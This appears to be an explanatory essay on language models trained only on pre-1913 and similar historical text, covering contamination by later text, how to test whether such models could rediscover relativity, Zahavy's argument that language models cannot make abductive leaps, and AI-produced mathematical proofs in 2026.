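The third model, TypewriterLM, has 7.2 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained it on 54 billion tokens, mostly from Harvard Library's books, and went to unusual lengths to keep modern ideas out. When they taught the model to answer questions, for example, every answer could use only the words of a passage from before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They also compared the three models:

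| Model | Text up to | Easy school science questions | Knew events before the cutoff | Knew events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

(The science scores are for the models before they learned to answer questions, and the other scores are for versions that had.)

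### Later text in old collections

The last column should be zero but isn't, because collections of old text contain some newer text. Some documents carry the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. An early version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the current one has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

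Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to their probable sources. When asked what year Czecho-Slovakia was founded, the model correctly answered 1918. The fact probably came from *Mineral resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The library's records can give a series' first year as the date for every volume, so later volumes passed the filter. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because later volumes of the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789, passed the filter in the same way.

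Researchers also look for leaks by measuring how much a description of an event surprises the model. If the model gives the description a probability P, and the description is n bytes long, the surprise per byte is

−log₂ P / n

For TypewriterLM, this averages 1.24 bits for events up to 1913 and 1.60 bits for later events. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for talkie using nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*, especially for events from the 1950s and 1960s.

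A rise like this is weaker evidence of a clean cutoff than it looks. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, whose surprise rises gradually, starting before the cutoff. The court chronicles that dominate its later training text stop at 1820, because officials did not compile the next set until 1856. Surprise also rose for the later years in other models of old Chinese, including one trained on the history used in the test. Surprise therefore depends on how much training text a model has about a period and on how the test text is written, and a few later volumes leaked into the training text would barely change it.

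Asking about particular events, as in the table, is more direct, but a model that recalls little of its training text will seem less contaminated by later text than it is. TypewriterLM showed knowledge of only 20.3 percent of events from before its cutoff. If the same rate holds for leaked events, its 0.6 percent score on later events suggests that about 3 percent of them (0.6 / 20.3) are in its training text. The same calculation gives 1.7 percent for talkie. Both figures are rough because they rest on about seven and nine questions.

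Even a leak of this size could spoil the Einstein test, because relativity became famous after 1919 and journals founded in the nineteenth century later discussed it at length.

### How much a success or a failure would prove

We can learn very little from the failures about whether language models in general could find relativity, because the models tested so far are weak. GPT-1900 got 36.7 percent on easy school science questions, where guessing among four answers would score about 25 percent. On a harder set it got 23.9 percent, no better than guessing.

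Poor scans make these models weaker than their size suggests. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books was only 30 percent as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same books, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Modern wording in test questions also lowers their scores. When Luo and colleagues rewrote common-sense questions in older English, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent.

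Even if no later text leaked into the training data, a success would be unconvincing because the prompt may supply part of the answer. In 1900 the photoelectric effect was one of many unexplained results in physics, so giving it to a model reveals which one matters. Einstein's elevator thought experiment reveals much more, since it contains his 1907 insight that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Failure despite such hints is stronger evidence of a model's limits than failure without them, and GPT-1900 mostly failed even with them.

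Modern models can also pass on modern ideas when no modern documents have leaked into the training text. GPT-1900 learned to answer questions from example responses written by a modern language model, and in later training Hla rewarded it according to a modern model's judgement. A judge model trained on text about relativity may give higher scores to answers that resemble relativity. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour. An earlier version of talkie answered in bulleted lists after this training.

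Finally, people choose which answers to report. If a model produces something like the idea of a light quantum by luck once in 1,000 answers, someone who reads 1,000 answers has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and will recognize it because Einstein already described the idea. A fair test would fix the prompts and the number of answers in advance, and report the wrong answers too.

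Asking a historical model about a later word without giving any evidence of what the word means would also be unfair. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports a similar test of a model of classical Chinese. The model's answer about the internet used the language of Qing dynasty manufacturing quotas, and its answer about Bitcoin drew on ancient rules for ritual jade. Both answers were grammatically perfect but completely wrong, though a scholar from that period would have had no better evidence of what the words meant.

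Today's leading models are powerful enough for an interesting test, but their training text already includes discoveries such as Einstein's. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to avoid this problem by turning known discoveries into puzzles that leave out the field's terms. Removing the terms may not be enough. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights pairs of rival explanations, such as relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, and asked which one reinterpreted what was already known. The test used three historical episodes and two invented ones. The model chose correctly 87 percent of the time when the prompt named everything and 48 percent of the time when it used meaningless names, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

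Relativity was the exception. The model got it right every time, even in disguise, because it contains the expression

1 / √(1 − v²)

which is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. The most famous discoveries are thus the worst ones for testing a modern model. The drop on the other episodes suggests that the model was remembering their history, although it is a fairly small model and there were only 12 trials for each.

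### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that larger historical models would fail too. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he uses general relativity to argue that language models are "structurally incapable" of one step in scientific invention. He starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Someone who knows the rule that rain wets the grass can use deduction to conclude from rain that the grass is wet. Induction is inferring the rule from many wet lawns on rainy days. Abduction is guessing from the rule and one wet lawn that it rained, or guessing a new rule if no known one explains the wet lawn.

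The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General relativity rests on axioms such as the equivalence principle, and Einstein had to get them from somewhere.
2. He did not get them by induction, because Newton's theory already fitted the data almost perfectly.
3. He did not get them by deduction, which only draws conclusions from axioms.
4. He got them by abduction, and specifically by imagining physical experiences such as falling.
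5. Language models handle words without any physical experience, so they cannot take this step.

The second premise is about error signals. A network learns by reducing its errors, and in 1907 the only known error was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had explained this by an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. Some researchers describe discovery as compression, the search for the theory that makes the following total as small as possible:

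length of the theory + length of the data, given the theory

Suppose Newton's theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, Vulcan's orbit another 100, and a theory of curved space 3,000. If both explanations account for Mercury's orbit and all the other data, the compressor keeps Newton and Vulcan because together they take fewer bits. It would switch only after later evidence, such as the bending of starlight that Arthur Eddington measured in 1919.

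This is a good objection to the idea that all discovery is compression of observations, but Zahavy chose a case that favors the objection. Planck arrived at the quantum while trying to understand measurements of radiation, and special relativity explained why an experiment had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. Induction might take a model further in cases like these than in Zahavy's.

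Zahavy acknowledges that physics before 1915 contained another kind of error signal. Maxwell's equations give light a fixed speed, c. In Newton's physics, light from a lamp moving at speed v should travel at c + v. Zahavy thinks an AI could notice such a contradiction in the scientific literature, much as it finds a bug in a program. But he argues that finding the error is different from finding the fix, and that nothing forced physicists to replace Newton's theory of gravity. Even so, a learner could use the contradiction to decide where to look, which the second premise seemed to rule out.

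The third premise is correct but incomplete. Zahavy thinks a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. It might even have saved Einstein some time. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had almost the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations disagreed with Newton's in weak, static gravity. The mistake caused a two-year delay. Zahavy lists seven principles that Einstein wanted his theory to satisfy. These have only 2⁷ = 128 subsets, so a computer could try leaving out each combination and see which conflicts disappeared. Coming up with the principles is the hard part, since no such list exists in advance.

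For the fourth premise, Zahavy distinguishes two levels of abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* explains that he accepts that language models can pick the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when diagnosing symptoms, but denies that they can invent a cause for which no linguistic template exists. Einstein said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, and Zahavy takes Einstein's elevator thought experiment to be a simulated bodily experience.

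That may be an accurate account of how Einstein worked, but the conclusion follows only if there is no other way to reach the idea. As with Ord's example of Darwin and the King James Bible, the new idea could be expressed in existing vocabulary: the thought about the falling man fits into one sentence of words that everyone knew in 1907. The argument doesn't show that a system could not reach that sentence by working with the many descriptions of falling, lifts and weighing scales in old books.

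The fifth premise is the weakest. A network trained only on symbols can form an internal model of something the symbols never describe, as the Othello network did with the board, though Othello is far simpler than physics. Zahavy cites the orbit model's failure to find Newton's law, but that model learned from coordinates rather than text, and it failed partly because of how the researchers encoded the coordinates.

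Zahavy proposes using a world model, a network that simulates an environment and lets an AI act in it. A video generator shows apples falling because apples usually fall in videos. Zahavy argues that to repeat Einstein's experiment, an AI would have to be able to cut the elevator's cable and see what happens. But a simulator trained on ordinary videos also learns from what usually happens, so it is not obvious why it should correctly predict what happens in a closed box in empty space.

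Other writers have come to similar conclusions. The newsletter The Ruffian stresses Zahavy's remark that scientists are often guided by convictions the data don't support, and adds the example of Michael Faraday, whose belief in an orderly creation led him to expect a unity behind separate forces. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, point out that AI's contributions to physics have moved away from theory. Early programs searched for equations, while recent successes such as AlphaFold, a model of protein shapes, predict very well without offering a clear theory. Shalyt and colleagues agree that AI lacks the ability to pose the right questions and invent guiding principles, but they describe this as a skill that researchers could give to AI systems, including language models.

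### What the proofs of 2026 add

During this debate, AI systems settled several of the most famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, with a great deal of help from AI, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved blowup without an outside force, as Terence Tao reported that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

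In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The result concerns two quantities that we can compute from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a grid of 20 rows, the determinant and the permanent are each a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut whose number of steps is roughly proportional to 20³, or 8,000. By the theorem, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows, so the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

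None of this directly refutes Zahavy, because he accepts that models can deduce. People had framed each of these questions, using concepts defined decades earlier. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis makes the same distinction and thinks AI has to come up with groundbreaking new conjectures, not just solve existing ones. Zahavy limits his proposed remedy to the physical sciences, though he thinks mathematics needs jumps of its own.

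But finding a proof takes more than checking that each step is valid, because logic allows countless steps and doesn't determine which are worth taking. A mathematician often has to guess an intermediate result that would explain why the theorem is true, or define an object nobody has defined before. This looks a lot like abduction. If AI systems do it well, they are more capable of the jump than Zahavy suggests, even if the axioms stay fixed. So it matters whether their proofs contain new definitions and objects or only combine known techniques.

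In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT and one of the researchers behind the orbit study, considers the disproof a genuine conceptual advance because the AI did not find it by brute force and introduced some new, small-scale abstractions. Mullainathan adds that, unlike Einstein's breakthroughs, the disproof still combined ideas from the existing literature.

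### A worked case: the quasi-Riemann hypothesis

Specialists have studied one of the major AI proofs closely enough to say what it is made of. It concerns the zeta function, which connects the whole numbers with the primes:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … = product over all primes p of 1 / (1 − 1/pˢ)

The formula works when s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers. The places where it equals zero determine how evenly the primes are spread. The important zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that this real part is always 1/2. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that the real part never exceeds some number c less than 1.

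Apart from constants and slowly growing factors, the error in a standard estimate of how many primes there are up to x is at most x^c. For x equal to a trillion, this is about a million if c is 1/2 and about 63 billion if c is 0.9. Before 2026, nobody had been able to show that this bound holds for any c below 1.

OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one relied on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn is well placed to judge, because he and Maksym Radziwiłł, of New York University, pioneered some of the techniques it uses.

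In Boden's terms, this is exceptional combinational creativity. People had failed to solve the problem for over 160 years, though some of the techniques are much more recent. The case shows how much recombination can achieve. It also makes a problem's difficulty weaker evidence that the solution contains new concepts, so the other famous proofs cannot count as evidence of new concepts just because the problems were hard. If mathematicians use one of these connections in other problems, they may well name it and come to regard it as a concept in its own right.

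### A proof that nobody can read

In November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis together with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the proof has passed several independent checks. There is no readable version. Alpöge tried to produce one, but the result, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", ran to more than 250,000 pages.

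So we know that the hypothesis is true, but not whether the proof contains a new idea. Every definition in a Lean file expands into the system's basic notions, so any concept in the proof is a recombination in one of the looser senses, as is the derivative once a mathematician has defined it in Lean. It is more useful to ask whether much of the proof depends on any of its definitions.

If a model used a new concept in a formal proof, the concept would leave a trace in the proof file. Writing out a notion of L symbols n times takes nL symbols, while defining it once and using a one-symbol name takes L + n. For a notion of 200 symbols used 1,000 times, that is 200,000 symbols against 1,200. A definition that saves this much space, appears in many separate parts of the proof and has no counterpart in existing mathematics would be a good candidate for a new concept, though it might only abbreviate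 repetitive steps.

In September 2026, before the Riemann proof appeared, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

For most of the history of mathematics, solving a great problem was a good sign of new ideas, because people could rarely do it without finding ideas they could then explain to others. The quasi-Riemann proof still fits that pattern, since number theorists are learning from it as they work through it. The proof of the full hypothesis does not, because if Claude formed a powerful new concept somewhere in those 17 million lines, no mathematician has learned it yet.
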